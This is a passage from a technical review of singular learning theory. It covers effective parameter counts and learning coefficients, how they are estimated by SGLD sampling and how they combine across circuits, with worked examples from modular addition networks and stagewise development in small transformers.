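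$$L_B(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_x\big\|f_\theta(x)-f_{\theta^*}(x)\big\|^2,\qquad N_{\text{eff}}(\varepsilon)=2\,\frac{d\ln V_B(\varepsilon)}{d\ln\varepsilon}$$

Here $V_B(\varepsilon)$ is the volume of weights with behavioural loss below $\varepsilon$. This loss is zero at the trained weights by construction, so they are always at a minimum. Any other weights with zero behavioural loss give the same outputs as the trained weights on the training inputs, but may give different outputs on other inputs.

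Their example of dependence on scale has one weight and a small constant $c$:

$$L=c^2w^2+w^4$$

At coarse scales the fourth power dominates. The permitted weights then form an interval of length about $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$, and the count is ½. At fine scales the quadratic term dominates, the length is about $2\sqrt\varepsilon/c$, and the count is 1. The two terms are equal at $w=c$, where each is $c^4$, so the crossover lies near $\varepsilon=c^4$. Bushnaq and colleagues print $c^{1/4}$, which must be a slip. Solving for the interval exactly gives

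$$N_{\text{eff}}(\varepsilon)=\frac12\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+4\varepsilon/c^4}}\right)$$

For $c=0.1$, the crossover is near 0.0001, whereas the printed power would put it near 0.56. The table compares this loss with the two earlier ones:

| Loss scale $\varepsilon$ | $w_1^2$ | $w_1^2w_2^2$ | $c^2w^2+w^4$ with $c=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
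| 0.000001 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| 0.00000001 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The count for the cross approaches 1 slowly because of the logarithm in its volume. It passes 0.99 only when the loss scale falls to about $10^{-86}$, far below anything a computer could measure. For some solutions, then, the limiting value has little relevance to practical measurements.

Choosing the scale is an open problem. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest choosing it to suit the research question. Someone comparing networks trained from different starting weights might use the typical variation between those networks.

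An effective parameter count differs from both description length and curvature. Description length covers the whole solution, while the learning coefficient gives only the extra bits needed for each further halving of the error, and it depends on how the network's weights produce the function. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a single-weight model that computes $w^8f_1+(1-w^8)f_2$, where $f_1$ copies its input and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. The table needs a far longer program than copying, but its effective count is ⅛ and that of copying is 1, because the loss hardly changes as $w$ moves away from 0, where the model computes the table. Hessian-based effective dimension typically adds up $h/(h+\alpha)$ over the eigenvalues $h$, with a constant $\alpha$ that discounts weakly curved directions. It works for quadratic losses but gives zero at the centre of the cross. In *A Basin-Selection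 Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) found that late in training the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, a measure of curvature, rose while the estimated learning coefficient was still falling.

### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly. The usual method draws random weights near the trained ones, with probability proportional to

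$$\exp\!\Big(-t\,L(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|w-w^*\|^2\Big)$$

A larger $t$ favours low loss more strongly, and a larger $\gamma$ pulls the samples closer to the trained weights. If the pull is weak and the multiplicity is 1, the volume law implies that $Z(t)=\int e^{-t(L(w)-L(w^*))}\,dw$ is proportional to $t^{-\lambda}$. The average excess loss of the samples is then

$$\mathbb{E}[L]-L(w^*)=-\frac{d\ln Z}{dt}=\frac{\lambda}{t},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat\lambda=t\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L]-L(w^*)\big)$$

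With a quadratic loss, each constrained weight adds $1/(2t)$ to the average and a free weight adds nothing.

Lau and colleagues set $t=n/\ln n$ for $n$ training examples and draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD):

1. Start at the trained weights.
2. Take a small gradient step on a random batch of examples, add the pull towards $w^*$, and add random noise.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and discard the early samples, during which the loss is still rising.
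4. Average the loss over the rest, subtract the loss at the start, and multiply by $t$.

For a million examples, $t$ is about 72,000, so a solution with $\lambda=100$ has an average excess loss of 0.0014. The estimate therefore describes the landscape at roughly that loss scale, not in the limit of zero excess loss.

The pull also affects what counts. If the loss along some weight is $aw^2$, that weight adds

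$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma/(2ta)}$$

to the estimated count instead of 1. With $\gamma=1$ and a million examples, a weight counts as a half when $a$ is about 0.000007, and one with much lower curvature hardly counts. Raising $\gamma$ to 100 raises this threshold a hundredfold.

### Comparison with known values

Deep linear networks are the main test case because Miki Aoyagi has derived a formula for their learning coefficients. For a network with ten inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs, which has 200 weights, the formula gives an effective parameter count of 75 if the target is zero and 84 if the target has rank 2. Describing a 10-by-10 matrix of rank 2 takes only 36 numbers, and the other 48 come from holding the unused part of the network at zero. A network with two hidden units has no unused part when it learns the same rank-2 target, so its count is 36. The same function can therefore have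 very different counts in different networks. Cullen and colleagues similarly found that the estimated count rose in proportion to the number of hidden units in nonlinear networks that had learned modular addition.

Lau and colleagues built random deep linear networks with between about a thousand and 100 million weights, and their estimates closely followed Aoyagi's values. The networks themselves generated the data, with almost no noise, so the training loss was nearly the same as the behavioural loss. The estimates remained accurate when the researchers first had to find a solution by training. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) also tried a small ReLU network, for which no exact value is known. SGLD agreed almost perfectly with a slower sampler that uses all the data at every step. Furman and Lau left open whether the estimates are accurate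 for nonlinear networks in general.

Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest coefficient among all the perfect solutions, but the solution Lau and colleagues sampled around could have a higher one. Hitchcock and Hoogland removed this uncertainty by building solutions whose own coefficients they could calculate. They compared five samplers and found that each could be right on average at some step size. But many plain SGLD runs broke down at the step sizes where the average was right, and plain SGLD also gave values that were too low at the solutions with the most slack. RMSProp-SGLD, which rescales its steps much as Adam does, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes. When the step is too large, RMSProp-SGLD fails obviously by giving absurd values or none at all, while plain SGLD can return a plausible wrong number.

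A sampler could pass every test on deep linear networks and still do badly on other loss landscapes. In deep linear networks, the learning coefficient is always half the difference in dimension between the weight space and the set of perfect solutions, but in general it can be lower. For example, the perfect solutions of $w_1^2w_2^4$ form the same cross as before, which has one dimension fewer than the plane, but the coefficient is ¼ instead of ½.

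Theory is beginning to supply tests for nonlinear networks. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, gives a bound that works like a shopping budget. Take a network with one input, ten tanh units, one output and no biases, whose target is zero. Near zero weights, its output is a series in $x$, $x^3$, $x^5$ and so on, and the term $x^s$ has a coefficient proportional to

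$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}a_i\,b_i^{\,s}$$

where $b_i$ is a unit's input weight and $a_i$ its output weight. Each term is an item priced at its power $s$, and the ten input weights provide a budget of 10. That buys the items priced 1, 3 and 5, and the last unit of budget buys a seventh of the item priced 7. The effective count is therefore at most $3\tfrac17$, although the network has 20 weights. The items get more expensive because small input weights suppress the higher powers. For networks with one input, these bounds agree with the exact values already known. An estimate well above such a bound would show that the sampler was at fault.

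### Unreliable estimates

The worst errors occur when the network is not at a minimum of the loss being sampled. The samples can then drift to lower loss than the starting point, which makes the estimate negative. In *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, Cai (2026) calculates the standard estimate for a loss with a constant slope $g$ and no curvature. The result is $-t^2\|g\|^2/\gamma$, a large negative number that depends on the sampler's settings and doesn't measure an effective number of parameters.

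Cai also tests an estimator that doesn't need the loss at the minimum. Under the volume law, the variance of the sampled losses is $\lambda/t^2$, so multiplying it by $t^2$ gives $\lambda$. Computing the losses on random batches adds to this variance, so Cai measures the added variance by evaluating the same weights on several batches, then subtracts it. For the loss $w_1^2w_2^2$ at $t=10{,}000$, an exact calculation gives 0.42. The estimator gave 6.7 without the correction and 0.43 with it. A simpler method, which subtracts the lowest noisy loss rather than the true minimum from the average loss, gave about 11.

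On small networks learning to recognise handwritten digits, the choice of method changed the whole story of training:

| Passes through the data | Average loss minus the checkpoint's loss | Average loss minus the lowest sampled loss | Corrected variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3,161 | 235 | 1,385 |
| 40 | 253 | 117 | 180 |
| 100 | 373 | 91 | 228 |

Averaged over five networks, $\hat\lambda$ rises steadily with the first method, falls steadily with the second, and falls then rises with the third. The variance method doesn't solve the problem of slopes either, since a constant slope gives it a large positive value. Cai therefore treats the results as measurements of local fluctuation at a particular scale, not as learning coefficients. Using the behavioural loss would avoid the slope, because every checkpoint is a minimum of its own behavioural loss, but it would also count weights that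 produce noise the network has not yet unlearned.

Even at a minimum of the loss, the estimate depends on the sampler's settings. Steps that are too small keep the sampler near its starting point, which makes the estimate too low, while steps that are too large make the sampler unstable. Theory is little help in choosing the step size. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that existing convergence proofs assume the gradient grows in a controlled way, which is not true even for deep linear networks with two layers.

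Researchers therefore tune the samplers by experiment. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) chooses settings that reproduce the known coefficients of deep linear networks. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) tries many combinations at several checkpoints until one gives healthy-looking loss traces at every checkpoint, and leaves the robustness of this procedure to future work. Comparing estimates made with the same settings is safer than relying on their absolute values. Lau and colleagues made such comparisons on an image classifier and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimate. They don't claim that the estimates were accurate, because the true values are unknown.

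## How the count behaves when a solution has several parts

If a network is a collection of circuits, its effective parameter count is the sum of the circuits' counts only if the solution needs every circuit and the circuits use separate weights. If one circuit can replace another, the total can be much lower than the sum.

### When every part is needed

Suppose that two parts have separate weights $u$ and $v$, and that each part's errors add to the loss:

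$$L(u,v)=L_1(u)+L_2(v)$$

Let $V_1(\varepsilon)$ and $V_2(\varepsilon)$ be the volumes of weights for which each part's own loss is below $\varepsilon$. If both losses are below $\varepsilon/2$, their sum is below $\varepsilon$, and if the sum is below $\varepsilon$, so is each loss. The joint volume therefore lies between two products:

$$V_1(\varepsilon/2)\,V_2(\varepsilon/2)\;\le\;V(\varepsilon)\;\le\;V_1(\varepsilon)\,V_2(\varepsilon)$$

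Both products shrink like $\varepsilon^{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}$, so the learning coefficients add, and so do the counts. For example, two parts with counts of 10 and 15 make a solution with a count of 25.

Algebraic geometers have a similar rule for complex numbers, but *Which powers of holomorphic functions are integrable?* (2008) states it with the sum capped at 1. The cap doesn't apply to losses, because a sum of real squares is zero only if every term is zero, whereas complex squares can cancel each other. *On real log canonical thresholds* (2007) notes that the real version can exceed 1. For example, the loss $w_1^2+w_2^2+w_3^2$ has a learning coefficient of 3/2.

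### Modules that share variables

The sum rule assumes that the parts do not affect each other. Bushnaq and colleagues, who proposed measuring the count at a chosen loss scale, use this to argue that networks made of weakly connected modules should have lower counts:

1. Each module has free directions, which are changes to its weights that leave its output the same.
2. If two modules share no variables, moving along a free direction in one cannot block a free direction in the other. The network keeps all the freedom of both.
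3. If the second module reads a variable $v$ from the first, a change that preserves the first module's output may still alter $v$, and with it the second module's output. Only the free directions that also preserve $v$ are sure to remain free.
4. Each further shared variable adds a constraint and can raise the count.

To measure the effect, they add a penalty to the first module's loss for changing any of the $m$ shared variables on the $n$ training inputs:

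$$L_{1,C}(\theta_1)=L_1(\theta_1)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^m\sum_x\big(v_i(\theta_1^*,x)-v_i(\theta_1,x)\big)^2$$

Weak connections cost less. If a connection of strength 1 removes $\tilde\gamma$ degrees of freedom, they estimate that one of strength $w_i$ removes

$$\gamma_i=\Big(1-\frac{2\ln w_i}{\ln\varepsilon}\Big)\,\tilde\gamma$$

and that a connection weaker than $\sqrt\varepsilon$ removes none. At a loss scale of $10^{-6}$, a connection of strength 0.1 removes two thirds of $\tilde\gamma$, one of 0.01 removes a third, and one of 0.001 removes nothing. Two connections of strength 0.01 therefore cost as much as one of 0.1. The formula assumes that the constraints are independent and equally costly at full strength, and Bushnaq and colleagues offer it only as a rough guide. If circuits are modules in this sense, one could look for them by dividing the network so that the total cost of the connections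 is as low as possible.

They claim only that modularity lowers the count if all else is equal. Their calculation holds the weights between the modules fixed, so it leaves out anything those weights add to the count. For example, a single linear layer might have 20 independently varying inputs and 20 outputs, with a modular target in which each half of the outputs depends only on its own half of the inputs. The two modules contain 200 weights, so the count is 200 when the other weights are fixed. But the other 200 weights have to stay at zero, because moving any of them raises the loss. The full count is therefore 400, the same as for a target in which every output depends on every input.

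Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the solutions with the lowest counts might not be modular, though they know of no compelling reason to expect this. The argument also assigns each direction of activity to one module, which doesn't fit circuits in superposition. The preference for low counts is a result about Bayesian learning, and gradient descent may or may not have the same preference.

### When one part is enough

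If either of two circuits can solve the task alone, the loss is zero whenever one of them is perfect. A product behaves this way:

$$L(u,v)=L_1(u)\,L_2(v)$$

Suppose that each loss ranges from 0 to 1 and that the share of weights with $L_i<\varepsilon$ is exactly $\varepsilon^{\lambda_i}$, with $\lambda_1<\lambda_2$. Integrating over the values of $L_2$ gives the share of weights for which the product is below $\varepsilon$:

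$$V(\varepsilon)=\frac{\lambda_2\,\varepsilon^{\lambda_1}-\lambda_1\,\varepsilon^{\lambda_2}}{\lambda_2-\lambda_1}$$

For circuits with counts of 10 and 15, the share is $3\varepsilon^{5}-2\varepsilon^{7.5}$. The second term shrinks faster as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, so the joint count is 10. The easiest way to reach a very low loss is to get the smaller circuit right and leave the larger one at almost any setting. If the circuits are equally large, the share is $\varepsilon^\lambda(1+\lambda\ln\frac1\varepsilon)$. The joint count is then that of one circuit, with an added logarithmic factor, as for the cross-shaped loss $w_1^2w_2^2$.

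The minimum applies when both circuits are complete, so learning a second circuit can lower the count. A network with only the larger circuit has a count of 15, which falls to 10 if the network later completes the smaller one as well.

*Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) gives two rules for combining the coefficients of single directions in weight space. The coefficients add when the directions are independent, but where directions cross, the smallest coefficient determines the total. The total therefore can't be worked out from the coefficients of the parts alone.

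### When a few of many circuits are enough

Suppose a network has $c$ circuits of equal size and needs any $k$ of them. The count depends on how the circuits' errors combine. If the loss is the sum of the $k$ smallest errors, the count is $k$ times that of one circuit, however many spares there are. Spare circuits add ways to reach a low loss, but each way still requires $k$ circuits to be right. If the circuits differ in size, the count is the sum of the $k$ smallest counts. Setting $k=c$ gives the sum rule, and $k=1$ gives the minimum rule.

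Errors can also multiply, as in

$$L=\sum_{|S|=c-k+1}\ \prod_{i\in S}L_i$$

where the sum covers every group $S$ of $c-k+1$ circuits. This loss is also zero exactly when at least $k$ circuits are perfect, because every such group then contains a perfect one. But near the point where all $c$ are perfect, there is a cheaper way to keep the loss below $\varepsilon$, which is to let every circuit be slightly wrong, by about $\varepsilon^{1/(c-k+1)}$. Each product is then about $\varepsilon$, and the volume shrinks like

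$$V(\varepsilon)\propto\varepsilon^{\,\lambda c/(c-k+1)}$$

No other way of dividing up the error gives a slower decline. The table shows the counts as multiples of a single circuit's count:

| Circuits needed | Smallest errors add | Errors multiply, 4 complete circuits | Errors multiply, 7 complete circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.75 |

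### Measurements on modular addition

Networks trained on modular addition are a natural test because they contain several circuits, one for each frequency. In 2023, Panickssery and Vaintrob estimated the count for such networks with various prime moduli $p$, averaging five runs for each. In networks that generalised, the estimate grew linearly, at about $8p$. By their reckoning, a single circuit needs at least $4p$.

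For comparison, they trained networks of the same design on random symmetric tables, which a network can only memorise. The estimate for these networks grew roughly as $p^2$. Up to $p=25$ it matched the number of training pairs, $0.8p^2$, apart from a constant offset. The match was worse for larger tables, up to $p=40$, probably because the networks were too small to memorise them well. At $p=25$ these formulas give about 200 for generalising and 500 for memorising, so the estimate distinguishes the two kinds of solution using only training data.

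The number of circuits made little difference to the estimated count. At $p=53$, different runs learned between four and seven circuits, yet all the estimates were within about 10% of one another. Under the sum rule, a network with seven circuits would have a count 75% higher than one with four.

Panickssery and Vaintrob suggest that the factor of two arises because the network needs at least two circuits. If the two smallest errors add, their suggestion explains both results, since the count is $8p$ however many circuits there are. If errors multiply, it explains only the second result, because the count would be 1.17 to 1.33 times that of one circuit. A real network adds the scores of all its circuits, so neither formula describes it exactly. The factor could also come from the estimates, which are hard to check in nonlinear networks.

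Counting the nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian would give a different answer. If the loss is a product and at least two circuits are perfect, every second derivative is zero, so the count is zero. If losing any circuit raises the loss even slightly, the Hessian has nonzero eigenvalues for all of them, and the count grows in proportion to the number of circuits. The measured values were not zero, and they did not grow in that proportion.

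The effect of network size is less clear. Panickssery and Vaintrob compared networks whose parameter counts differed by more than a factor of three, and the estimate rose only slightly with size. Cullen and colleagues found that their estimates grew in proportion to width, and they conclude that a wide network is not just a narrow one with idle units. The design of their networks may explain the difference. They have one hidden layer and fixed input codes, and McCracken and colleagues found that such networks learn all the available frequencies rather than just a few.

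Cullen and colleagues also derive a formula for the final count, $K(3p-1)$ for $K$ hidden units. With $p=53$ and 1,024 units, the formula gives 161,792 for a network of 162,816 weights. It subtracts only one weight per unit, because scaling a unit's input weights up can be offset by scaling its output weights down. The result is a reference value for a network that uses all its units in a generic way, so we can learn little from it about how simple modular addition is. They derive a count between 5,565 and 54,272 for memorising, but with the first layer frozen, so the two results are not comparable. Their measurements are better evidence that generalising solutions are simpler. Averaged over 100 runs, the estimated count rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen pairs improved.

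### Redundant circuits that still help

The minimum rule assumes that losing a redundant circuit costs nothing, but in the experiment with digits and patterns it did cost something. The formula for sloped canyons, with its small cost now written as $a^2$, shows how the rule can still hold approximately:

$$L=w_1^2w_2^2+a^2\,(w_1^2+w_2^2)$$

This is an illustration, not a model of any trained network. Each weight again stands for what is missing from one circuit, so a weight of 1 means the whole circuit is missing, which raises the loss by $a^2$.

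At loss scales well above $a^2$, the cost is too small to matter, and the low-loss region is the familiar cross. Well below $a^4$, the quadratic terms dominate and the region is a small disc with area $\pi\varepsilon/a^2$, so the count is 2. In between, a good approximation is

$$N_{\text{eff}}(\varepsilon)\approx1+\frac{1}{\ln(4\sqrt\varepsilon/a^2)-1}$$

For $a=0.01$ and weights between −1 and 1, the exact values are:

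| Loss scale $\varepsilon$ | Effective parameter count |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.70 |
| 0.0001 | 1.20 |
| 0.000001 | 1.36 |
| 0.00000001 | 1.84 |
| 0.0000000001 | 2.00 |

The count is near 1 at coarse scales, as if either circuit were enough, and 2 at fine scales, as if both were necessary. A Hessian count is 2 at every scale, because second derivatives describe only the immediate surroundings of the solution.

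The modular addition estimates are probably coarse. A sampling estimate describes the loss landscape at an excess loss of about $\lambda/t$. If Panickssery and Vaintrob used the standard $t=n/\ln n$ and trained on 80% of the 2,809 pairs for $p=53$, a count of 424 corresponds to an excess loss of about 0.7. Losing a circuit could raise the loss considerably without standing out at that scale. Repeating the estimate at larger values of $t$ would test this, because the counts for networks with four and seven circuits should then diverge.

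Panickssery and Vaintrob expect the count to be independent of the number of circuits only when regularisation is moderate. With strong regularisation, the circuits are small and the network relies on each of them, so the count should grow with their number. With very weak regularisation, they expect the estimate to stop being meaningful.

### Rises and falls during training

If sub-solutions form one after another, the count should change as they do. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated it throughout the training of a language model with about 3 million parameters and two attention layers. They divided training wherever the curve of the estimate was briefly flat, then checked what the model had learned in each stage:

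| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one |
| 900–6,500 | Uses positions and learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Forms previous-token heads |
| 8,500–17,000 | Forms induction heads and starts to use repeated passages |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

Further runs from different starting weights gave similar divisions. However, some changes began before the stage in which they became visible. The heads that later formed the induction circuit began passing information to each other in the second stage, before this was visible in their attention patterns or the model's predictions.

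Bayesian learning theory suggests a reason for the count to rise. A Bayesian learner with $n$ examples favours the region of weights where $nL+\lambda\ln n$ is smallest. Suppose a more complex solution lowers the loss by 0.01 but raises the count by 20, and so raises $\lambda$ by 10. The learner switches to it when $0.01n$ exceeds $10\ln n$, at about 9,100 examples. This is only an analogy for ordinary training, which passes over the data in many small steps.

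The estimate also fell at times, for example while the previous-token heads formed. Hoogland and colleagues saw a larger fall in a second transformer, which had to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. It first learned to ignore the examples and predict zero, then learned to use them. The estimate then fell for most of the remaining training, while many weights in the final normalisation layer shrank to zero and the model got worse at handling unusually large inputs. Those weights probably explain part of the fall, because when they are zero, many other weights have no effect on the output.

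No existing theory of training predicts these falls, though a Bayesian learner would favor a lower count at the same loss. Under the minimum rule, the count could also fall because a smaller circuit has formed that can do the same job as a larger one. Nobody has tested this explanation for the previous-token heads.

Cai's comparison showed that the trend can depend on the choice of estimator, and this problem applies to all these curves. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates by keeping the sampler close to each checkpoint, but stability does not guarantee accuracy. The stages' agreement with separate measurements of the model's behaviour is better evidence for them than the estimated values are.

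### Counts for single heads

A count for the whole network doesn't show which part has changed. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) estimated the count of each attention head by holding all other weights fixed, in language models of the same two-layer design. The heads' counts followed similar curves early in training and then diverged. Heads with the same function had curves of similar shape, and a clustering algorithm that used only the curves largely grouped the heads by function. In the second layer, heads with simple functions such as induction or matching brackets ended with low counts, while heads that memorised many common token sequences ended with high ones.

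Wang and colleagues also varied the data used to measure the loss. Two induction heads had nearly equal counts on ordinary training text, but one had a much higher count on computer code. Deleting that head hurt the model most on repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters, which is consistent with the head partly specialising in code.

The counts of single heads do not generally add up to the count of the group. Three losses with their minimum at zero show what can happen:

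| Loss | Count of $u$ with $v$ fixed | Count of $v$ with $u$ fixed | Joint count |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u^2+v^2$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $(u+v)^2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $u^2v^2$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The sum is too high in the second row because a change in $u$ can make up for a change in $v$. It is too low in the third row because each weight can vary freely as long as the other stays at zero.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, compared joint and separate measurements of the eight first-layer heads of Pythia-1B on a bracket-matching task. Deleting all eight heads together did far more damage than the separate deletions added together, which indicates that the heads can compensate for one another. Yet the joint count was only 5.8% below the sum of the single counts. Such a small gap is expected at a fine loss scale,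 where even a replaceable head makes some difference. The method may also contribute, because if the sampled weights stay very close to the trained ones, the estimate approaches a sum of curvatures, which adds up across heads regardless of how they interact.

Ji and colleagues followed all 144 heads and MLPs of this model through 154 checkpoints. They had already identified a circuit of 26 components by deleting and altering parts of the network, so they could check the count against independent evidence of what each component did. For components outside the circuit, changes in the number of constrained directions had a typical correlation of 0.47 with changes in the effect of deleting the component. For components in the circuit, the correlation was only 0.09. They attribute this to the circuit's components growing stronger along directions that the data already constrained. The count can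 therefore show that a circuit has formed but will largely miss its later growth.

They also found that samplers with standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size, far enough to change the model's predictions. Such estimates don't describe the immediate surroundings of the trained weights, but they still carry some information. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated counts for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and compared them with how far they could compress each model before its loss rose by a set amount. Models with higher counts were harder to compress. When they compressed models by storing the weights with fewer bits, the relationship was close to linear over much of training.

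### Whether the stages need the count to explain them

A simpler account explains most of the stages in the small language model. Some abilities require components that the model doesn't have yet. The model can't learn sequences of three or four tokens well until it can use positions, and an induction head is of little use until a previous-token head exists. As with the attention heads and matrices earlier, each ability then follows an S-shaped curve that starts when its missing components become usable. On this view, the changes in the count are a by-product, and one could explain the stages without the count.

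This is a good objection to the claim that the loss landscape's geometry drives development, because Hoogland and colleagues found the two changing together and did not test which causes which. It is a weaker objection to using the count to detect changes. Someone who measures previous-token attention has to know in advance that it matters, while the count can reveal a change that nobody was looking for. The simpler account also doesn't explain why the count fell while the previous-token heads were forming.

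According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers have so far matched changes in the count to known events only after training, and nobody has yet used it to predict a transition. Advance warning would make the count more useful as a detector. Small transitions may also be too numerous to separate. If a large model learns an ability through thousands of small changes spread over many weights, the count could rise smoothly throughout.

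Interventions on the training data can test the causal claim more directly. *Patterning* (2026) uses susceptibilities, which measure how a model's components respond to small changes in the data, to choose how much weight to give each training example. Reweighting the data made the induction circuit of a small language model form earlier or later. A second experiment used a parenthesis-balancing task that two algorithms could solve, and targeting the algorithms' learning coefficients steered training towards one or the other.
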